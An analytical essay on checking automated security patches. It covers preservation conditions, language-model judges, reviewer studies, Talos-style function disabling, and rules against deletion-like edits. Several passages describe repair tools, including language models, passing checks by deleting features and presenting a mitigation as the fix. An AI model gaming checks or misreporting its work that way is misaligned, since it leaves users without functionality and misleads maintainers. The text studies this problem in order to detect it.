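A legitimate repair may change how a program reports an error. Suppose `read_name` already returned 0 for a message in the wrong format, and a patch moves all the validation into one place that returns −1. Both versions reject the message, but an exact comparison of return values would flag a regression. Treating every error as "rejected" removes this false alarm, but it would also hide a real regression if the caller retries after one error code and gives up after another.

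In *Poracle* (2023), Ismayilzada, Rahman and colleagues have the user add a preservation condition to the failing test. This condition specifies when the original and patched programs should produce the same output. A fuzzer then varies the test's input and runs both programs. If an input meets the condition and the outputs differ, Poracle classifies the patch as incorrect.

For `read_name`, the condition could be `msg[0] <= 16`, with the return value and the buffer as the output. Patches B and D would fail, and A and F would pass. The 17-byte name would no longer cause a problem, even without a sanitizer. To allow the new error code, the user could also require the message to be in the right format.

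The method depends on the user getting the condition right. If the user wrote `msg[0] <= 8`, patch D would pass. A repair tool that wrote its own condition could make the same mistake in both the condition and the patch, so the condition should come from someone else. Writing one condition is still much less work than specifying the whole function, because the original program provides the expected outputs.

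### Language-model judges

CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind, combines several of these methods. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists static and dynamic analysis, fuzzing, differential testing and SMT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied. CodeMender also has a language-model judge that compares the original and modified code. In one example, the judge checks whether a modified function is functionally equivalent to the original. If the judge finds a problem, the agent revises the change.

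The judge examines code, not a fixed set of runs, so it could in principle detect a lost side effect that no test input exposes. It could also miss one or flag a harmless change. Requiring equivalence suits that example because CodeMender was adding bounds annotations to existing code, not repairing a known flaw.

Popa and Flynn give no accuracy figure for the judge. They report that CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, but human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so that number doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. The closest figures are for DeepDiff's agent, which flagged 79 percent of wrong patches and 19 percent of correct ones without running anything. That agent used a different model and different instructions, and the errors were artificial, so CodeMender's judge would still need its own test.

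### Human reviewers

People make the final decision on CodeMender's patches, and developers would have to resolve DeepDiff's false alarms. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) studied what such reviewers look for. They analyzed valid responses from 79 Master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant examined four vulnerabilities in Java projects. For each vulnerability, they rated two patches, one written by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and chose the better one.

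Participants strongly preferred patches that they believed preserved existing functionality. A one-point advantage in that rating, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of choosing a patch by about 2.6, slightly more than the 2.5 for understanding how the fix worked and the 2.1 for believing that it removed the vulnerability. The study included too few professionals to establish which ratings mattered to them.

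These effects reflect what reviewers believed. Iannone and colleagues had confirmed by hand that all eight patches fixed the vulnerability and preserved the original behavior, so there was no lost feature for participants to miss. The experiment shows that reviewers care about functionality, but not that they would notice patch D's wrong limit.

Reviewers are also influenced by who they think wrote a patch. After each choice, Iannone and colleagues falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two patches, then let them choose again. Some switched to the patch labeled as human-written, although most didn't mention authorship in their explanations. Earlier, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, had asked 72 Master's students to judge patches from automated repair tools, including patches that may have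 been wrong. According to Iannone and colleagues, that work found reviewers more willing to accept a patch from a specialized security tool than from a general one. A team that wants reviewers to judge the code could show them the inputs on which the patch changed the program's behavior, and hide the patch's author until they have decided.

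## When removing functionality is the right response

If attackers are already exploiting the overflow in `read_name` and a proper fix is two weeks away, it would be sensible to ship patch C today, with a note that the next release will accept names again. Until then the feature is gone, but nobody can use the overflow to overwrite the program's memory. Such a change is a mitigation, meaning that it blocks an attack without repairing the underlying defect, and it may remove a feature to do so. The same change would be a failure if a repair tool presented it as the fix.

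### One backdoor, three removals

Attackers once broke into the servers that distributed ProFTPD, a file-transfer server, and planted a backdoor in its source code. They altered the function that builds replies to the HELP command so that one particular argument opened a shell with full control of the machine (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017, *Talos*).

Removing code could mean three different things here:

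- A maintainer deletes the planted lines. Nobody should ever have had that shell, so this is the complete repair.
- A maintainer makes the whole function return an error until a clean release is ready. HELP stops working for a while, and users know why. This is a mitigation.
- A repair tool makes the whole function return an error and reports the vulnerability as fixed. HELP never comes back. This is a functionality deletion.

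The mitigation and the false repair can be identical character for character, so no analysis of the code can distinguish them. Even when two patches differ, automatic checks often miss whether a patch fixes the cause or only blocks the crash. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), Wang, Basque and colleagues compared their agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Replaying the PoC, running the projects' tests and replaying variants of the PoC showed no significant difference between the two. Experts who compared the patches without knowing which tool had written them preferred Kumushi's on 68 of 144 bugs and Codex's on 39, and found that Kumushi more often repaired the root cause.

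A validator therefore needs information from outside the program, including whether anyone is supposed to have the behavior that the patch removes and whether the patch is meant to be permanent. For a temporary patch, it also needs a record of which losses the program's owner has accepted and when they end. A repair tool can label its own patch as temporary, but only someone responsible for the program can say which behavior users are entitled to keep.

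### Talos and the existing error path

Huang and colleagues built Talos for the time between a vulnerability's discovery and the release of a patch, which averaged 52 days in the four servers and one database they studied. Administrators can sometimes protect themselves in the meantime by changing a setting, but the researchers found a suitable setting for only 25.2 percent of the vulnerabilities they checked. Such settings also tend to disable too much. One flaw in the web server lighttpd affected a single login method, but the only setting that avoided the flaw turned off all login methods.

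Talos adds one line to the vulnerable function:

```c
int example_function(...) {
    return <error_code>;
    /* original function body */
}
```

This is patch C, except that Talos tries to choose a value that the function's callers already treat as an error. It finds the value by analyzing the source code:

1. A developer lists the functions that the program uses to log errors. The five programs had between one and four each.
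2. Talos looks in the vulnerable function for a branch that logs an error and then returns a constant. It uses that constant as the error code.
3. If there is no such branch and the function returns a pointer, Talos uses NULL, provided that at least one caller checks for NULL.
4. Otherwise, Talos tries to infer the code from related functions. If a caller logs an error whenever the result isn't zero, for example, Talos can return 1.
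5. If that fails too, Talos disables all the functions that call the vulnerable one, as long as it has error codes for them.

`read_name` has no error path of its own. If its caller logs an error for negative results, Talos could infer that −1 signals an error. This makes a caller less likely to mistake −1 for a length and pass it to `memcpy`, but one still could, because Talos doesn't confirm that every caller handles the error. In the database SQLite, Talos wrongly concluded that a function could return NULL, and SQLite crashed when the caller used the pointer without checking it. Huang and colleagues accept occasional crashes because a crash is less harmful than letting an attacker corrupt memory or steal data.

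Talos could disable 75.1 percent of the functions in the five programs. The researchers switched off 320 functions one at a time, and the program still passed the tests of its main features in 71.3 percent of the trials. Multiplying the two rates gives what they call an effective coverage of 53.5 percent, about twice the 25.2 percent coverage for settings.

That comparison is rough. The Talos figure is based on a count of functions and the assumption that vulnerabilities are spread evenly among them, whereas the settings figure is based on a count of real vulnerabilities. The settings figure also includes Internet Explorer and Microsoft Office, which have many more useful settings. For the four servers alone, it is about 14 percent, so Talos's advantage may be larger there than in the overall comparison.

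Talos also blocked all 11 real exploits that the researchers tried, although they had chosen vulnerabilities that it could cover. In eight cases the program lost little or nothing. For example, the web proxy Squid had a flaw in the code that handles requests for part of a file. With that code disabled, Squid sent the whole file instead. In the other three cases, the flaw was in code that processes most or all web requests, so disabling it made the server reject nearly everything, which is hardly better than turning the server off.

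The main drawback of Talos is the lost feature. Developers can insert the line only when they need it, which adds no overhead, or build a switch into every function in advance and activate the relevant one from a configuration file. The built-in switches slowed the programs by 1.3 percent on average. Either way, Talos needs only the name of the vulnerable function, not a proof of concept or an understanding of the bug.

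Linux developers debated a similar tool, called killswitch, in May 2026. The proposal by Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer, appears in a reply from Moore (2026), in *[PATCH] killswitch*. An administrator types one line containing the name of a kernel function and a return value, and the function then returns that value without running. The mitigation lasts until the next reboot. Leitao (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] killswitch* explains that this would be useful at Meta because a company may run hundreds of kernel versions, and each needs its own live patch, a fix applied to a running kernel.

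Switching off a function can also remove protection. Liu (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] killswitch*, quotes an exchange in which Moore asked whether killswitch should be able to disable `capable()`, which checks whether a process has a particular privilege. Forcing that function to return a nonzero value would grant the privilege to everyone. Levin answered that this would be the administrator's responsibility. That may be acceptable for a person typing a command, but an automated tool should have a list of functions that it may not disable.

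### Mitigations that act only on bad runs

Talos blocks good runs along with bad ones. A narrower mitigation intervenes only when something has gone wrong.

*Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) introduced ClearView, which does this for compiled Windows programs without their source code. ClearView observes a program in normal use and learns conditions that always hold, such as an upper limit on a variable. When a monitor detects an attack, ClearView picks a nearby condition that the attack violated. It then patches the running program to take corrective action whenever that condition fails, and checks that the patch stops the attack without disrupting the program. For `read_name`, ClearView might learn that the length never exceeds 16 and reduce any larger length to 16, as patch F does.

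In ClearView's evaluation, a hostile team attacked the Firefox browser through 10 vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues judged that ClearView had successfully patched nine of them and that at least four of the patches were correct. ClearView only has to keep the program running safely, so its patches don't have to be correct, and for some attacks it isn't clear what the correct output would be.

The patched browser also handled 57 harmless web pages that ClearView had not seen before, which is good evidence that ordinary browsing still worked. But the conditions ClearView learns depend on the runs it observes. If `read_name` never received more than 12 bytes in those runs, ClearView could learn a limit of 12 and start cutting longer valid names short.

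Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMechanic*, use a language model to write mitigations of a fixed form. Their system handles accesses outside the bounds of a buffer. The model finds the pointer involved and the start and end of its buffer, and the system checks these against data from a debugger and a sanitizer. It then inserts a guard just before the dangerous access, which ends the program if the pointer is out of bounds. In `read_name`, the result would look roughly like this:

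```c
for (int i = 0; i < len; i++) {
    if (i >= 16) exit(0);
    out[i] = msg[1 + i];
}
```

All 17 good inputs behave as before. The other 239 make the program exit just before the first bad write, so an attacker can still stop the service but can't corrupt its memory.

Zheng and colleagues tested CodeMechanic and two general repair agents on 101 real bugs, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to five attempts per bug. They counted a patch as plausible if it stopped the PoC, then inspected every plausible patch by hand.

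| System | Plausible patches | Acceptable as mitigations | Equivalent to the developers' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 |

The second-to-last column also includes the patches in the last column. The 17 equivalent patches are surprising, since a developer's fix usually rejects the bad input and lets the program continue. The comparison may have covered only which inputs each version blocked, not what happened afterward.

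CodeMechanic produced the most acceptable mitigations, but a third of its plausible patches (17 of 51) broke the program's intended behavior. PatchAgent, which is allowed to edit any code, had almost the same share of bad patches. So restricting the form of an edit doesn't guarantee that the condition in it is right.

Some of CodeMechanic's bad guards were too strict. One checked whether element `i` of an array came before position `i`, which is never true, so the program would exit every time it reached the guard. This is the same problem as Kali's forced condition, but the patch looks like a bounds check. Other guards contained a memory address copied from the debugger. The address is meaningless in the next run, so these guards may leave the bug exploitable and fail as mitigations, which can give up a feature but must still block the attack.

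The guard's `exit(0)` is also a poor choice because it signals success. A script that checks only the exit code, as the libtiff tests do, would treat the run as normal. Exiting with an error code would make the lost functionality visible.

### Rules about the form of an edit

If nobody has stated which behavior a patch may remove, a tool can fall back on banning edits that look like deletions. Tan and colleagues derived their rules by reading the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced. They looked for features that were common in wrong patches and nearly absent from correct ones, and grouped them into seven prohibitions:

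- Don't remove a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or a call to a function with "error" in its name.
- Don't remove an `if`, a `switch` or a loop.
- Don't remove the only statement in a block.
- Don't remove an assignment to a variable that a later `if` tests.
- Don't remove an assignment that a loop needs in order to stop.
- Don't insert a `return` or `goto`, except after the last statement in a block.
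- Don't insert a condition that is always true or always false.

The table applies these rules to the six patches for `read_name`.

| Patch | Rule it breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: reject lengths above 16 | Inserted `return` | Wrongly rejected |
| B: delete the assertion and the copy | Removed assertion and loop | Rightly rejected |
| C: return −1 at once | Inserted `return` | Rightly rejected |
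| D: reject lengths above 8 | Inserted `return` | Rightly rejected, but not because of its limit |
| E: loosen the assertion | None, if the tool edits the assertion in place | Wrongly accepted |
| F: shorten long names to 16 bytes | None | Accepted, whether or not shortening is acceptable |

Patch A has the same form as one of Tan and colleagues' examples of a forbidden edit, in which SPR inserted `if ((type != 0)) return;` before a call that reports an error. A tool that followed the rules would have to choose patch F, which silently shortens names, over patch A, which reports the problem to the caller.

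The tool could also write patch A differently:

```c
if (len <= 16) {
    /* original assertion, loop and return */
}
return -1;
```

The new `return` now comes after the last statement, so the rule against early exits appears to allow it. Replacing 16 with 8 would let patch D pass in the same way. The rule accepts one version of a patch and rejects another that behaves identically.

Tan and colleagues added the rules to GenProg and SPR and tested both on 86 bugs. The modified GenProg removed less functionality than the original on 19 bugs, and the modified SPR did so on 10. When a tool produced the same patch with and without the rules, the rules made GenProg 1.4 times as fast and SPR 1.7 times as fast. The rules also left reviewers fewer patches to check. On one group of bugs, they cut SPR's output from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 of the missing patches were wrong.

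However, the rules barely changed how many bugs the tools repaired correctly. GenProg's correct repairs fell from three to two, and SPR's rose from 12 to 13. The repair GenProg lost was in PHP and deleted an `if` statement. The number of bugs with a plausible but wrong patch fell only from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR. Once the rules had blocked one wrong patch, the tool usually found another. Tan and colleagues present the rules as a way to give developers better hints, not as a test of correctness, and their results support that use.

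Banning only deletion is even less effective. Tan and colleagues also tested a version of GenProg that could not delete statements, and it sometimes inserted an early `return` that skipped many lines instead. A tool limited to a fixed list of edits has few such substitutes, but a language model can write the same behavior in many ways.

### When models delete too little

A ban on deletion would also rule out correct repairs that consist of removing code, such as three of Kali's patches. In July 2026, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues found in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* that language models often leave in place code that should be removed.

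One study examined patches by five models for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects. In 29.0 percent of the patches that passed the tests, the model kept logic that the developers had removed and added a condition around it or code to bypass it.

The researchers then selected 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' patch. For each, they added a check that fails if a particular piece of the deleted code remains. Four newer models attempted every task.

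| Model | Passed the original tests | Also removed the code | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.8% | 44.1% | 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.8% | 41.2% | 20.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.5% | 52.9% | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9% | 29.4% | 23.5 |

These drops don't measure how many patches were wrong. The new check examines the source code, not the program's behavior, so it has the same weakness as a rule against early returns. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could keep the code and still be a valid repair.

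For a security patch, though, leftover code can matter even if every test passes. A guard in the ProFTPD backdoor that rejected the known argument would stop the known attack, but the program would still contain the code that opens the shell. Many of the patches in 1Password's study were fragile in the same way.

Language models can therefore remove useful features or keep obsolete code, depending on what the checks reward. Deleting a useful feature may be the easiest way to pass if the only check is that the program stops crashing. When the tests cover existing features but don't check whether obsolete code remains, a model is less likely to fail them by adding a guard than by deleting anything.

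Models also have trouble with deletion itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues built a second benchmark of 200 tasks that only require deleting code from one file. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 79.0 percent of the tasks, and the weakest solved 18.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 74.0 percent. When the researchers gave it the exact lines to delete, its success rate rose only to 80.5 percent, and most of its remaining failures came from deleting too much or adding new code.

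Training a model to delete more has a similar side effect. When the researchers added deletion examples to a small model's training data, its success rate on the benchmark rose from 6.5 to 13.7 percent. The share of tasks in which it left required deletions unfinished fell by 13.9 percentage points, but the share in which it deleted too much rose by 6.2. A repair tool that simply encouraged or discouraged deletion would probably reduce one error while increasing the other, so it needs a way to identify which code should be deleted.

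### Repairs that must withdraw behavior

The hardest cases are vulnerabilities in features that work as their users expect. Suppose a server still accepts connections encrypted with an old cipher that attackers can now break. These connections succeed without a crash or a sanitizer report. The fix is to stop accepting the cipher, which will cut off any device that supports nothing newer.

If any run that doesn't crash counts as good, all these connections are good runs. A preservation constraint would then require the patched server to keep accepting them, and a differential test would report each refusal as a regression, while the unpatched server would pass. Exact repair with memory safety as its specification would also wrongly require the server to accept these connections, because it preserves every output of the original that doesn't violate memory safety.

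Overly broad permissions cause the same problem. ProFTPD's `mod_copy` module had vulnerabilities that let people read and write arbitrary files on the server without logging in. An attacker's copy command could run without errors and return a success message. By this standard, even the HELP backdoor could count as protected behavior, since opening a shell isn't a crash.

More test inputs won't help, because the disagreement is about what the server should do. Someone has to state which behavior the patch withdraws and what should replace it. With that statement, a validator can divide the requirement into three parts, where P is the original program and P′ the patched one:

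```
for every input x:
    safe(P′, x)
    withdrawn(x)                  ⇒  P′(x) is an allowed replacement
    good(P, x) ∧ not withdrawn(x) ⇒  P′(x) = P(x)
```

For `mod_copy`, the withdrawn inputs could be all copy commands from clients that have not logged in, and the allowed replacement could be a "permission denied" error. The original code fails the second requirement because it carries out those commands. Talos's workaround meets the second requirement but fails the third because it also refuses copy commands from logged-in users. A patch that checks for a login before copying can meet all three. If the server should also restrict which files a logged-in user may copy, the statement has to include that restriction.

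A patch sometimes needs to replace the behavior it removes with a working alternative instead of a refusal. If a client supports both the old cipher and a newer one, the patched server should connect with the newer one, even if the original server would have chosen the old one. A statement that said only "refuse the old cipher" would allow a patch that drops the client altogether. Old regression tests that expect a connection with the weak cipher should also be changed to expect the replacement behavior.

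Maintainers can use the same kind of statement to authorize a mitigation. Those who use Talos on `mod_copy` could declare all its copy commands withdrawn until they install a fixed version. The validator would then accept the workaround as a temporary patch, but reject it if it also disabled ordinary downloads. Once the fixed version is installed, the broader withdrawal ends and the validator should again require copy commands to work for logged-in users.

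The repair tool must not write this statement for its own patch, because it could then justify patch C by declaring every name withdrawn, just as it could silence a warning by declaring it false. A maintainer could write the statement from the security advisory before the tool starts work, and the tool could propose changes to it for someone else to approve.

Even a maintainer may not know who depends on the old behavior. Differential testing can help, provided that a difference on an input the patch deliberately stops supporting doesn't count as a failure. Running recorded connections through both versions of the server would show which clients switch to the newer cipher and which lose access, so the maintainers could warn the owners of the clients that lose access before releasing the patch.
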